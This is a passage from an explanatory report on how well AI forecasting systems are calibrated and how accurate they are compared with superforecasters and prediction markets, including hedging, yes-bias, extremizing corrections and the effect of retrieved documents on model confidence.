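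Sample size and question mix probably also explain some of the difference. Only 28% of KalshiBench questions were about sports, and its small sample inflates ECE. Grok 4's ECE was 0.043 on Yang and colleagues' full set but 0.117 on a subset of 100 events with the same kind of information. GPT-5's ECE fell from 0.042 on the full set to 0.020 on the subset.

A model that achieved an ECE of 0.04 on Prophet Arena had recent news and a market price in its prompt. It may not be as well calibrated on questions for which no market exists, such as whether a company will meet an internal deadline.

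### Accuracy compared with expert forecasters

The best-known recent results compare the overall accuracy of AI systems and people, which is not the same as calibration.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In tests of the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, the p-value was 0.41 for the highest-ranked system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The systems may therefore be as accurate as the superforecasters, but these tests don't show that they are.

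Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions.

Metaculus compares human and AI forecasters in a tournament series called FutureEval. Ten professional forecasters and many automated systems, or "bots", answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the other questions and combines their forecasts into a team forecast. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

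| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes zero (p = 0.935) |

The change between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is far too large to be explained by chance variation in the questions, since the intervals are far apart. Wilson (2026) notes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the change from spring to summer is not significant. The professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins, so the average difference was close to zero.

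Individual professionals kept more of a lead. In spring, nine of the ten beat every single bot. In summer, four did.

An AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. The Cup is an open competition in which people and bots compete individually. According to the Hindustan Times, AI systems also took second and fifth place. One developer, Jeffrey Liang, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours by his own estimate. But the human entrants were not necessarily the best forecasters available, and the scoring rewards those whose forecasts are closest to the truth for longest, which favours a bot that can follow the news around the clock.

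### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, objects that ForecastBench compares today's AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, although they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment cites earlier experiments in which teams did better than individuals. ForecastBench uses the median of the superforecasters' forecasts, which captures some of the benefit of a group but none from discussion.

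The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its baseline is old. The comparison depends on ForecastBench's adjustment for difficulty, which becomes less reliable over time. The institute also warns that results may shift as more questions resolve, and says the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead.

Repeated testing is another concern. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who expected that, with enough entries, one would eventually pass the human score by chance. The concern applies most to claims about the highest-ranked system, and less to the claim that several systems from different companies are close to the superforecasters.

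Metaculus's results are stronger evidence that the gap has narrowed, because both teams answered the same questions in the same season. The 2026 results no longer support the description of Metaculus's professionals as leading the bots "by a large margin", which Good Judgment had cited in support of its own position. Neither comparison has tested whether superforecasters working as a team would beat the best AI systems.

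Good Judgment's example of human superiority is also weak. It is a *Financial Times* comparison of superforecasters, an AI system and market prices on US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI system only matched the market, and its explanations referred heavily to market-based forecasts. In September 2025, the superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market stayed in the low 90s and the AI system fell below 90% for a time. The cut happened, so the superforecasters got the best score. But one success can't show that 100% was the right probability, because an event with a 92% chance also usually happens.

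The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026, which would provide a more recent baseline. A news search found no results from that round.

### Bare models and complete forecasting systems

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the systems that match expert forecasters as commercial models inside a "scaffold", a program that leads the model through a long research process. Cassi's system generates sub-questions and search queries, then retrieves recent documents and filters them. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring bot tournament, runs several search services in parallel and combines multiple forecasts.

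Simpler setups have fallen behind. Metaculus also enters its own bots, most of which give a model a news summary and one standard prompt. One won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025, and another came second the next quarter. In spring 2026, for the first time, none reached the top ten. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports similar results from the Metaculus Cup. Among participants who answered more than 75% of the questions, such bots placed 37th of 51 in summer 2025, 23rd of 42 that autumn and 33rd of 54 in spring 2026.

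The gap between ordinary models and the specialized systems may not last. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind, but this estimate does not come from a test.

Combining forecasts from more bots helps only up to a point. In spring 2026, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Much larger teams did clearly worse because they included weaker bots. In summer, the ten-bot team scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

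The choice of models also matters, because averaging forecasts can't remove errors that all the models share. Li and colleagues found that the four Claude models' errors on the same question had an average correlation of 0.75 for newer events, compared with 0.53 for older ones. Averaging their four forecasts therefore reduces error much less than averaging four independent ones would.

There is much less evidence about adjusting a forecast after the model has made it. Yang and colleagues asked five models separately for the probability of "yes" and the probability of "no", then averaged the first figure with 100% minus the second. On 100 events, this lowered ECE for four of the five models, for instance from 0.046 to 0.028 for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5's ECE rose slightly, from 0.020 to 0.023. These differences are small compared with the chance variation in a test of that size.

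Another method, counting how often a model answers "yes" in ten attempts, made forecasts worse. GPT-5's Brier score rose from 0.165 to 0.239 and its ECE from 0.020 to 0.071. The method suits factual questions better than forecasts. A model that assigns an event a 70% probability may sensibly answer "yes" all ten times, which this method would record as 100%.

The evidence on calibration and the evidence on accuracy mostly come from different systems. The ECE figures are for models released in 2025 that answered a single prompt, while the claims of parity are for the more elaborate systems of 2026. The published comparisons don't include ECEs or reliability curves for these newer systems. Telling the Future, a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says that AI agents are "sometimes too confident in their reasoning", but gives no figures.

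Betting profits don't show whether a system's forecasts are well calibrated. The Hindustan Times reports that a Preseen developer turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the market's history. But an account that attracts attention because of its profits is a poor sample of a system's forecasts. Even a representative profit would show only that the system was often on the right side of the market price, which an overconfident forecaster can do too.

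### Long-range, conditional and one-off questions

Most of the results above concern events a few weeks or months away. The spring FutureEval questions resolved between January and May 2026, and the Metaculus Cup lasts about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have an advantage when forecasting years ahead, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this rigorously.

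The main obstacle to measuring calibration on future events is the wait for outcomes. Nobody can score a ten-year ForecastBench forecast made in 2026 until 2036, when the model that made it will be long out of date, and backtests of new models can't cover such long periods either. Good calibration at one month doesn't guarantee it at five years, because the longer forecasts must also reflect how much more uncertain events become with time.

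Some evidence suggests that AI systems do better relative to prediction markets when an event is further away. On Prophet Arena, several leading models had better Brier scores than the market long before resolution, while the market did better in the final hours. This comparison can only go back to when a contract opened, so it provides little evidence about forecasts made years ahead.

Conditional questions ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as a recession if the central bank raises interest rates. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they partly misunderstood the task. The institute's experts, who were preparing a new test, thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters but expected gradual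 improvement. This second-hand account contains no figures and nothing about calibration.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because a tester can use only those whose condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance, 500 forecasts yield about 100 usable ones. Even a calibrated conditional forecast may not help a policymaker who wants to know what effect a policy would have. For example, recessions may be more common after interest-rate cuts because central banks cut rates when the economy is already weak. A forecast can reflect that pattern without estimating the effect of the cut.

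One-off events have few close precedents, so a forecaster can't just look up how often similar events have happened. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions a better test of forecasting such events than dataset questions, so it treats Cassi's lead on market questions as significant. But the two types of question overlap, as the previous section noted. Prophet Arena deliberately included some events with recurring formats, so its results may not carry over to unprecedented events.

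Breakdowns by subject and question type are inconclusive because the groups are too small. On 34 geopolitical questions in the Polymarket test, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 had 0.229. Geopolitics was Opus 4.1's best subject and Opus 4.6's worst. In FutureEval's spring tournament, the bot team beat the professionals on numerical questions, with a score of 3.47, and lost on yes-or-no questions, with −2.51. This fits the view that AI systems do best where data are plentiful, but there were only 21 numerical questions.

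Calibration can be measured on one-off events, because the events don't need to resemble each other. A tester would have to decide which questions count as one-off before seeing the forecasts, then report separate reliability curves for one-off and recurring questions.

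## Hedging, yes-bias and other systematic errors in forecasts

A forecaster can be wrong in a consistent direction, which expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show. The correction depends on the direction, because moving every forecast further from 50% helps a forecaster who is too cautious but harms one who is overconfident. In 2024 and 2025, researchers often described language models as too cautious. A standard correction for caution improved one AI forecasting system in 2025 but made another slightly worse in 2026.

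### How each error appears on a reliability curve

Hedging means giving forecasts that are too close to 50%. Yes-bias, or acquiescence, means giving "yes" too high a probability. A reliability curve can distinguish the two. The table gives points on the curve for three invented forecasters. The yes-biased forecaster always gives odds (the probability of yes divided by the probability of no) that are twice as high as they should be.

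| Forecast | Events that happen: hedging | Overconfidence | Yes-bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 22% | 5% |
| 30% | 19% | 38% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 70% | 81% | 62% | 54% |
| 90% | 98% | 78% | 82% |

The hedging forecaster's curve is steeper than the diagonal line of perfect calibration and crosses it at 50%. The overconfident forecaster's curve crosses at the same point but is flatter. The yes-biased forecaster's curve is below the line everywhere. Bad luck can also put a curve below the line if the outcomes of many questions share a cause.

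Status-quo bias, the tendency to overestimate the chance that things will stay as they are, is harder to see because "yes" means change in some questions and no change in others. Suppose a model gives ministers a 10% chance of leaving office when 20% of them actually leave. If the question is whether they will stay, its forecast is 90% and only 80% stay. A calibration curve that pools both wordings makes the model look overconfident. The tester should convert every forecast into a probability of change before plotting it. If the model underestimates change, the curve will then be above the diagonal.

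Round-number clustering hardly changes the calibration curve, but it shows up in a count of forecasts at each value. The chat models in the LifeEval test, for example, mostly used multiples of 5%. Rounding otherwise calibrated forecasts to the nearest 5% adds only about 0.0002 to the Brier score on average. It matters more for rare events, because a model that never goes below 5% overstates a 1% risk at least fivefold.

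Anchoring means staying too close to a figure in the prompt, such as a market price. A calibration curve alone can't reveal it, because forecasts that copy a well-calibrated price are well calibrated too. The tester has to vary the figure, and could do so by putting 30% in half of the prompts and 70% in the other half, with a note that the number is random. If the average forecasts are then 45% and 55%, they differ by 10 points, a quarter of the difference between the random numbers.

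Yang and colleagues found that models given market prices in their prompts mostly stayed near those prices but gave less extreme probabilities. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a forecast near 100% even when the market did. The comparison covered only contracts that resolved yes, which makes any cautious forecast look too low, so it doesn't show that the models hedged too much. If 80% of the contracts priced at 90% resolve yes, a forecast of 80% is calibrated, but it is worse than the price on every contract that resolves yes. Over all contracts in that test, Llama 4 Scout had a lower ECE than the market price, so its caution was not necessarily a mistake.

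### Agreeing with a statement and forecasting an event

Schoenegger and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models' average forecast was above 50% on questions that resolved yes about as often as no. This resembles acquiescence in surveys, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Later studies tested models for this tendency, but they used yes-or-no questions about texts and logic rather than forecasts.

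Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, analysed five models' answers to 37,975 variants of questions about legal documents. A neutral version offered two options, such as "valid" or "void". Other versions asked whether a clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was. In English, models answered "no" to the yes-or-no version 31% to 203% more often than they chose the equivalent option, such as "void", in the neutral version. For GPT-4o, the count rose from 1,265 to 2,145 out of 3,394. Results in German and Polish showed no consistent pattern.

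Braun concluded that models lean towards the word "no", even when it signals agreement. The counts for the "disagree" questions fit this poorly. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" is equivalent to choosing the first option in the neutral version. GPT-4o chose that option 2,129 times but answered "no" only 1,476 times, and the other four models also answered "no" less often than they had chosen the first option. Braun's percentages instead compare the "no" answers with the number of times the model chose the second option. When we compare equivalent answers, the models seem to lean towards rejecting the statement, whether that requires a "yes" or a "no". The neutral version may instead have favoured whichever option came first.

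Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, found that 15 of 29 models leaned towards answering "yes" and 14 towards "no". They asked the models whether conclusions followed from statements, such as whether someone who is "probably" going to a party "might" be there. They measured bias as accuracy when the right answer was "yes" minus accuracy when it was "no", and it ranged from −0.66 to +0.84.

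Bias differed even between models from the same developer. It was −0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and +0.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the Qwen 3 family, it was +0.84 for the smallest model, −0.57 at 4 billion parameters, +0.28 at 8 billion and −0.39 at 14 billion. Hasan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the same models may behave differently in ordinary use.

A model's yes-or-no answers can lean one way even when its probabilities are unbiased. Suppose a model gives each of 100 events a 40% chance, and 40 of them happen. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but if it has to choose between yes and no, it should answer "no" all 100 times. Conversely, a model with no general tendency to agree with statements might still give new laws too high a chance of passing because it underestimates how long parliaments take.

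Forecasting results are better evidence of yes-bias in forecasts than survey-style tests are. In Nel's test on prediction-market questions, Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast was about 44%, while 40% of the events happened, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Asking a question and its opposite

A tester can look for yes-bias before any outcome is known. Suppose the tester asks a model how likely a central bank is to cut interest rates in June and, in a separate conversation, how likely the bank is to leave rates unchanged or raise them. Exactly one of the two must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. If the model answers 70% and 50%, they add up to 120%. If the bias raised both answers equally, each is 10 points too high, and the consistent forecasts are 60% and 40%.

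A model's probabilities for a question and its negation are weak evidence of bias if only one such pair is tested, because the model's answers vary from run to run. The tester should add the two probabilities in each pair and average the sums over many pairs. An average clearly above 100% indicates yes-bias, and one clearly below it indicates a bias towards no. If the average is close to 100% but individual sums vary widely, the forecasts are noisy.

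Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, ran a version of this test on GPT-5.1 with web search. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write the opposite of each of 1,587 ForecastBench questions. The forecasts for a question and its opposite should add up to 100%. The average squared difference between their sum and 100% was 0.047, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 22 points. The typical difference was larger for questions from prediction markets (28 points) than for those from datasets (13 points).

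Chance accounted for about 85% of this squared error. Averaging ten runs of each question reduced the squared error by 76%, and averaging ten independent runs should remove 90% of the chance variation. The rest corresponds to a lasting inconsistency of about 8 points per pair. Squaring removes the sign, so these figures don't show whether the sums were usually too high or too low. With a typical difference of 22 points, 100 independent pairs would give the average sum a standard error of about 2 points, which is small enough to detect a yes-bias that raises sums by 5 or 6 points.

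The wording of the opposite question can change a model's answer. Hasan and colleagues compared questions such as "Is it incorrect that...?" with "Is it not correct that...?", which have the same right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 24% of the first kind and 85% of the second. People often use "Is it not...?" to invite agreement, so a "yes" is ambiguous. Describing the opposite outcome directly, as in the interest-rate example, and asking for a probability avoids this ambiguity.

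Pairs can't reveal hedging, because a cautious forecaster who gives 56% and 44% instead of 60% and 40% still reaches 100%. A question with several possible outcomes can reveal it. If four candidates are equally likely to win an election, a hedging forecaster moves each one from 25% towards 50%, and the total rises above 100%. The table applies both tests to the three invented forecasters from the first table:

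| Forecaster | Sum for a 60/40 pair | Sum for four equally likely outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 100% | 100% |
| Hedging | 100% | 139% |
| Overconfident | 100% | 52% |
| Yes-biased | 132% | 160% |

Yuan and colleagues also tested sets of three or more outcomes. The probabilities typically summed to a total about 47 points away from 100%. Averaging ten runs reduced the squared error by only 21%, so the errors were mostly persistent, unlike those for pairs. Again, the published figures don't show whether the sums were too high or too low, so it's unclear whether GPT-5.1 was hedging or overconfident. Neither test detects status-quo bias in pairs, because a model that wrongly gives change 10% and no change 90% still has probabilities that sum to 100%.

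Yang and colleagues tested the simplest remedy for an inconsistent pair of answers, which is to average the first with 100% minus the second. Answers of 70% and 50% become 60%. Yuan and colleagues tried a more general version that makes the smallest changes needed to bring all related forecasts into agreement. This method improved GPT-5.1's Brier score by 2.8%, compared with 6.6% from averaging ten runs of the original question without requiring consistency.

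### Pushing forecasts away from 50%

The usual correction for hedging replaces a forecast p with

corrected forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

The correction raises a forecast's odds to the power a. If a is 1, the forecast doesn't change. A higher value pushes forecasts away from 50%, which forecasters call "extremizing", and a value below 1 pulls them towards 50%. At a = √3, or about 1.73, a forecast of 70% becomes 81%, because its odds rise from 2.33 to 4.34.

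The expected Brier score gets worse with the squared distance between the forecast and the true frequency. The correction therefore helps if the true frequency is closer to the corrected forecast than to the original one:

| Original forecast | Corrected forecast | Correction helps if events happen more than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 63% of the time |
| 70% | 81% | 76% |
| 80% | 92% | 86% |
| 90% | 98% | 94% |
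| 95% | 99.4% | 97% |

The requirement is hard to meet for the highest probabilities. Claude Opus 4.5 did not meet it in Nel's test, where only 14 of the 20 events it rated most likely happened. If each of those 20 forecasts had been 95%, which was their average, the correction would have worsened their average Brier score from 0.27 to 0.30.

The formula also treats yes and no symmetrically, so it can't remove yes-bias. It would turn the inconsistent forecasts of 70% and 50% into 81% and 50%, raising their sum from 120% to 131%. A longer version of the formula multiplies pᵃ by a second number, d, wherever it appears. Setting d to 0.5 and a to 1 halves the odds of yes, which would exactly correct the forecasts of the yes-biased forecaster in the first table.

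### Evidence from the AIA Forecaster

Halawi and colleagues reported hedging in 2024, when forecasting systems used models such as GPT-4. The best-known later claim of hedging comes from *AIA Forecaster*, a 2025 report on a system from Bridgewater AIA Labs in which several agents search the news and make separate forecasts. A supervising agent investigates their disagreements and produces a combined forecast. The system then applies the formula with a = √3 to correct that forecast.

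The report states that language models hedge too much, probably because of training on human feedback, but it doesn't test that explanation. In one of its two examples of o3's reasoning, the model estimated a 62% chance that a corporate bond index would rise over a month, then settled on 60%, and the index did rise. This example is weak evidence of hedging because 60% was close to the historical rate of 61% that the model had cited.

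In the other, clearer example, the question was whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold a world record a month later. The model calculated that the record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, but lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks. Some caution still made sense, because the Paris Olympics took place during that month.

On 498 ForecastBench questions, the correction improved the Brier score of the averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076, or 5.6%. Forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80% improved most, because the formula barely changes forecasts near 50%, and forecasts that are already extreme and right have little room to improve. Changing the prompt to discourage hedging had little effect.

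The developers took the value √3 from earlier theoretical work rather than choosing it to suit these questions. Fitting the formula to the same benchmark, leaving out each question in turn, gave a slightly better score of 0.1071. Fitting it to a different set of questions gave 0.1104, which was still better than no correction but lost almost half of the gain.

Averaging may account for part of the improvement. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds separate evidence that justifies 70%. Together, their evidence justifies about 84%, but their average forecast is 70%. An average can therefore be too cautious even if the individual forecasts aren't. The correction also improved the superforecasters' median forecasts, which did best at a = 1.72. These results support correcting combined forecasts, but they don't show that a single forecast from a language model is too close to 50%.

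### Whether newer models still hedge

In other tests, hedging depended on the model and the prompt. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that most models were overconfident, especially when they gave high probabilities. Qwen-32B gave near-certain probabilities to events that happened about half the time, and GPT-4.1 was close to calibrated only for forecasts up to about 70%. But when a "narrative" prompt replaced a direct request for a forecast, two Claude Sonnet models gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. A correction that suited one prompt would therefore have made forecasts from the other worse.

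In a 2026 study from the same lab as the AIA Forecaster, Yuan and colleagues used the same formula with the same value of a, but the correction made GPT-5.1's Brier score 1.7% worse. Several differences in setup could explain the reversal. Yuan and colleagues corrected single forecasts instead of averages, used a newer model and different questions, and told the model that its score would penalize overconfidence.

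In another of their comparisons, multiplying every GPT-5.1 forecast by the same number slightly below 1 improved the Brier score by 1.2%, which suggests that the forecasts may have been too high. That could reflect a small yes-bias or overconfidence about likely events. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, and there seems to be no published reliability curve for forecasts by any model released in 2026, so it is unclear whether the newest models hedge.

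Metaculus's bot tournament results also don't clearly support a standard adjustment away from 50%. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that recalibrating bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025 improved their Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Such a fitted correction can move forecasts toward or away from 50%, so the improvement doesn't show that the bots were hedging. Dai and colleagues also used a fitted correction, which reduced Claude Sonnet 4's ECE from 0.104 to 0.034, so their result doesn't show hedging either.

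After the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus surveyed the developers and compared their methods with their bots' scores. Bots that extremized their forecasts tended to score lower (correlation −0.30 across 41 bots, uncorrected p = 0.055), but none of the 33 features in the survey was significantly related to scores after correction for multiple tests. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* cautions that the sample may not be representative, because the developers of only 48 of the 180 scored bots answered. In *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers Spring 2026*, one developer reports giving up fixed corrections, both extremizing and hedging, about halfway through.

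Some developers do the opposite of extremizing and cap their forecasts, for instance by never going above 95%. In Metaculus' autumn 2025 survey of 39 developers, 38% of the prize winners did this, although *FutureEval* (2026) says "most winners" in its short summary. Among the winners, capping had a correlation of +0.48 with the score. In the spring 2026 survey, which also included bots that won nothing, the correlation was −0.03.

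Whether a cap helps depends on how often a bot's most confident forecasts are wrong. Under a logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, lowering a forecast from 99% to 95% worsens the score by 0.04 if the event happens and improves it by 1.61 if it doesn't. The cap improves the average score if more than about 2.5% of the bot's 99% forecasts are wrong. A bot that sometimes misreads a question or relies on old news could easily exceed that rate, even if its other forecasts are too cautious.

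## What retrieved documents do to confidence

Giving a language model relevant documents before it answers usually makes it more accurate, but it can also make its confidence less reliable, because accuracy and confidence often change by different amounts. For example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 70% while average confidence rises from 50% to 90%, the model's overconfidence doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points. If average confidence rises only to 55%, the model is underconfident by 15 points.

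### Accuracy and confidence on medical questions

Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested nine models on 2,206 four-option medical questions. The models received no document, an explanation supporting the right answer, or three explanations from unrelated questions. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, and calibration error with a version of ECE that has the same number of answers in each group. The table shows results for three of the models with the documents placed before the question. Its confidence column combines the published averages for right and wrong answers.

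| Model and documents | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, none | 38% | 40% | 2.2 |
| Llama 2 70B, supporting explanation | 73% | 50% | 22.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, three irrelevant | 32% | 39% | 7.2 |
| Phi-3.5, none | 52% | 57% | 5.6 |
| Phi-3.5, supporting explanation | 86% | 96% | 9.8 |
| Phi-3.5, three irrelevant | 52% | 85% | 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, none | 60% | 63% | 4.0 |
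| Qwen2.5-72B, supporting explanation | 90% | 81% | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, three irrelevant | 46% | 66% | 20.4 |

The supporting explanation raised accuracy by 30 points or more in all three models, but their calibration got worse. Llama 2 and Qwen2.5-72B became underconfident because their confidence rose less than their accuracy. Phi-3.5 became slightly more overconfident. Irrelevant documents hurt Phi-3.5's calibration more, raising its confidence by 28 points without improving its accuracy.

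Ozaki and colleagues write that supporting documents improved calibration in the Phi and Qwen models. Their figures show this only for Qwen2.5-14B, whose calibration error fell from 12.1 to 8.6 points. The documents were explanations taken from the question set itself, and an ordinary search would seldom find a text that argues so directly for the right option.

### Adding useless or false passages to a correct one

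Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested what happens when a search returns the right passage along with others. They gave four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions from four sets and asked for an answer and a confidence figure. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the extra passages, which were irrelevant, related to the subject but unhelpful, or false, meaning that they supported a wrong answer. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B, with ranges where Liu and colleagues varied the position of the correct passage:

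| Passages | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passage only | 0.093 | 0.684 |
| Correct passage and two related | 0.139–0.145 | 0.574–0.590 |
| Correct passage and two irrelevant | 0.162–0.164 | 0.533–0.564 |
| Correct passage and two false | 0.445–0.525 | 0.431–0.599 |
| Related passages only | 0.258 | 0.690 |
| Irrelevant passages only | 0.273 | 0.738 |
| False passages only | 0.777 | 0.416 |

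Related and irrelevant passages raised the model's average confidence even though they added nothing useful. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model became more confident simply because it had more text. The effect on calibration was smaller in a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where irrelevant passages raised ECE from 0.108 to between 0.116 and 0.124.

False passages harmed calibration differently. They increased ECE mainly by lowering accuracy, while average confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone. This was a severe test, because the false passages outnumbered the correct one two to one.

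Liu and colleagues also ran real searches of Wikipedia with two common search methods. Average ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.58 across the four models. For Llama-3.1-8B it was at least 0.41, much worse than in any of the artificial conditions without false passages. The artificial passages may have been easier to recognize as useless than real search results. Grading could also explain part of the difference, because an answer counted as right only if it contained the reference wording, and a model that has just read the correct passage is more likely to use that wording.

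### When none of the documents helps

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, varied the number of helpful documents. They used simple factual questions that a single document could answer, and chose unhelpful documents that resembled the question in wording or meaning. They reported Brier scores, not ECE, and left out refusals. The table shows a small Llama model's scores on English questions (lower is better):

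| Documents | Agreement among 16 answers | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.445 |
| Ten unhelpful | 0.192 | 0.139 |
| One helpful, nine unhelpful | 0.026 | 0.208 |
| Five helpful, five unhelpful | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| One helpful, nineteen unhelpful | 0.028 | 0.042 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that calibration is worst when none of the retrieved documents helps. That was true when confidence was measured by agreement among answers, but when the model stated its confidence in response to a single prompt, calibration was worst with no documents at all. Whether unhelpful documents appear to do harm could therefore depend on which method a tester uses.

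A helpful document also improves the Brier score by making more answers right. Results for Qwen2.5-7B help separate the two effects. Without documents, 41% of its answers were right and its Brier score was 0.245. With one helpful document among ten, 86% were right and the score was 0.079. Giving every answer 86% confidence would have scored 0.12, so the model's confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With ten unhelpful documents, only 17% were right and the score was 0.325, worse than the 0.25 from giving every answer 50% confidence.

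Unhelpful documents also raised Qwen's refusal rate from 3% to 36%. The rate was the same, 36%, on questions that Qwen could usually answer from memory, so its refusals gave almost no indication of which questions were beyond its knowledge.

Models were strongly overconfident when every retrieved document was unhelpful, but tended to be underconfident when one document contained the answer, except on questions they couldn't answer at all without it.

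### When a document contradicts the model's memory

How far a model should trust a document over its own memory depends on how reliable each one is. Suppose a model's remembered answers are right 80% of the time and the documents it finds are right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent and two wrong answers never match, only the document will be right in 18% of cases, only the memory will be right in 8%, and both will be wrong in 2%. When the two disagree, the document is right in 18 of 28 cases, so a model that follows it should give 64% confidence, not 90%.

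| Memory is right | Document is right | Document is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 64% |
| 20% | 90% | 88% |
| 20% | 50% | 44% |

A model's memory of obscure subjects is weak, so a good document deserves almost as much confidence as it would on its own. If the documents are also poor, the model's confidence should stay low whichever answer it chooses.

Liu and colleagues give an example of such a conflict. Llama-3.1-8B was asked about the home planet of a character in *The Simpsons* and received three passages that named three different planets. It noted the contradiction but still chose one of the wrong planets, with 80% confidence.

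They then trained the models on about 2,000 examples to judge each passage before answering. The examples followed these rules: ignore irrelevant passages, and rely on memory when no passage helps or when passages contradict each other. On questions with artificial passages, Llama-3.1-8B's ECE fell from 0.411 to 0.266. With real Wikipedia searches, the average ECE across the four models fell from 0.49 to 0.30 with one of the two search methods. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped by about five points, while the other three models became slightly more accurate. Just putting the rules in the prompt also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ECE on the artificial passages, to 0.314.

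The rule for contradictions suits facts that the model learned correctly and that haven't changed, but it would cause errors after a change of office-holder. If an old page names the former minister and a new page names the current one, a model that falls back on its memory will choose the former minister. The dates of the pages are better evidence than the model's memory in that case.

Another way to avoid conflicts is to search only when the model is unsure. *When to Trust LLMs* (2024) reports that retrieval made low-confidence answers much more accurate but could make high-confidence answers worse, apparently because the documents introduced misleading information. Its rule was to search when confidence fell below 80% on one question set and 70% on another. But models can be highly confident in outdated answers, and a system that follows this rule would not search in those cases.

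### Search and ratings of scientific certainty

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report much better results for search. They asked models to predict the confidence labels on 300 statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports, in which scientists rate their findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48.7% right without search and 89.3% with it. Three people without expertise in climate science averaged 36.2%.

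This test measures whether a model can predict experts' level of certainty, not whether its confidence matches the accuracy of its own answers. A model could label most statements correctly and still be 99% confident in the labels it got wrong. The IPCC prints each label at the end of the sentence it applies to, and the reports are online, so a search may have found the original sentence with its label. Lacombe and colleagues report no check for this. The 40-point increase is therefore weak evidence that search helps a model judge certainty for itself.

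They also varied how long Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason before answering, without search. On the climate statements, its labels expressed on average 6% more certainty than the experts' with no reasoning and 21.3% more with a limit of 384 tokens. On a second set of statements, about whether substances cause cancer, the excess rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a little reasoning, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576.

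Accuracy therefore did not fall steadily with more reasoning. With 300 statements, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of five to six points, and the peak and low point are the highest and lowest of many settings. Overstated certainty increased on both sets, but this result comes from one model and again concerns the experts' certainty rather than the model's own.

### Retrieval in forecasting

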